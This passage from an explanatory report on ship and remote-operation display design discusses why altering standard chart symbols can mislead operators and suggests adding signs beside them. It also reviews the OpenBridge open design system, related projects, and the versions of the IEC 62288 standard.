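| Direction of a symbol | The direction in which the object is moving |

Suppose a designer enlarges the true-scale outline of an offshore structure by half to show that a ship will reach it soon. A structure 80 metres wide would appear 120 metres wide, extending 20 metres too far on each side. An operator could misjudge how much room there is to pass.

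Many of the symbols consist of thin lines in a prescribed colour, which fading would alter. A half-opaque yellow fault symbol would look paler on a light chart and could be hard to see. Giving a doubtful object a dashed outline instead could lead mariners to mistake it for a virtual aid.

A safer method is to leave the standard symbol unchanged and add a sign beside it. The IEC standard does this with two small arcs beside a ship's symbol, which show that a message has arrived from that ship. The arcs can move to the other side to avoid covering something else. A designer could put a question mark beside a contact with a doubtful identity. The designer would still have to check that the new sign does not conflict with an existing one, obtain any necessary approval and test whether operators notice it. Markers that grow as an event approaches could go on a separate layer, without changing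 the size of any standard symbol.

IEC 62288 applies to displays on ships, so a shore centre may have more freedom. IALA notes that traffic centres ashore can have extra requirements specific to a port, coastal state or area. But under the MASS Code, remote operators should have qualifications at least equal to the international standards for seafarers. They have therefore probably learned the ships' symbols already and could misread altered versions, even if the rules allow them.

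### OpenBridge

OpenBridge is an open design system for maritime workplaces, with shared guidelines, icons and interface components. The project released the components as open-source code in April 2026. Marine Link's *OpenBridge Open-Source Code Library Designed to Boost Shipping Safety* (2026), which credits OpenBridge as its source, reports that the system covers ships' bridges, engine control rooms and remote operation centres. The claim that it will improve safety and efficiency comes from the project itself.

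Consistent icons could help an operator who moves between ships with equipment from different manufacturers. The OpenRemote research project aims to extend the system to remote workstations. According to SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, the project's goals include helping people at different sites share an understanding of a situation and improving how they work with automation. These are goals rather than results, but they are close to the aims of agent transparency.

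Using OpenBridge does not guarantee that a display meets the rules. OpenBridge's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises developers to adapt each application to the regulations for its type and area, and says the project does not yet offer a service for checking and approving products. An OpenBridge list of regulations cites the 2014 edition of IEC 62288, but the European Commission gives the current version as the 2021 edition with a 2024 amendment. Designers should therefore check each symbol against the current standard.

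Ocean News' *Fugro and Ocean Industries Concept Lab Unify Offshore Control Systems for Safe* describes work by the survey company Fugro and a design laboratory in Oslo to apply OpenBridge to remote operations ashore. The article's claim that standard controls will "remove the potential for error" is promotional and comes without test results, and a standard icon can still show a wrong classification.
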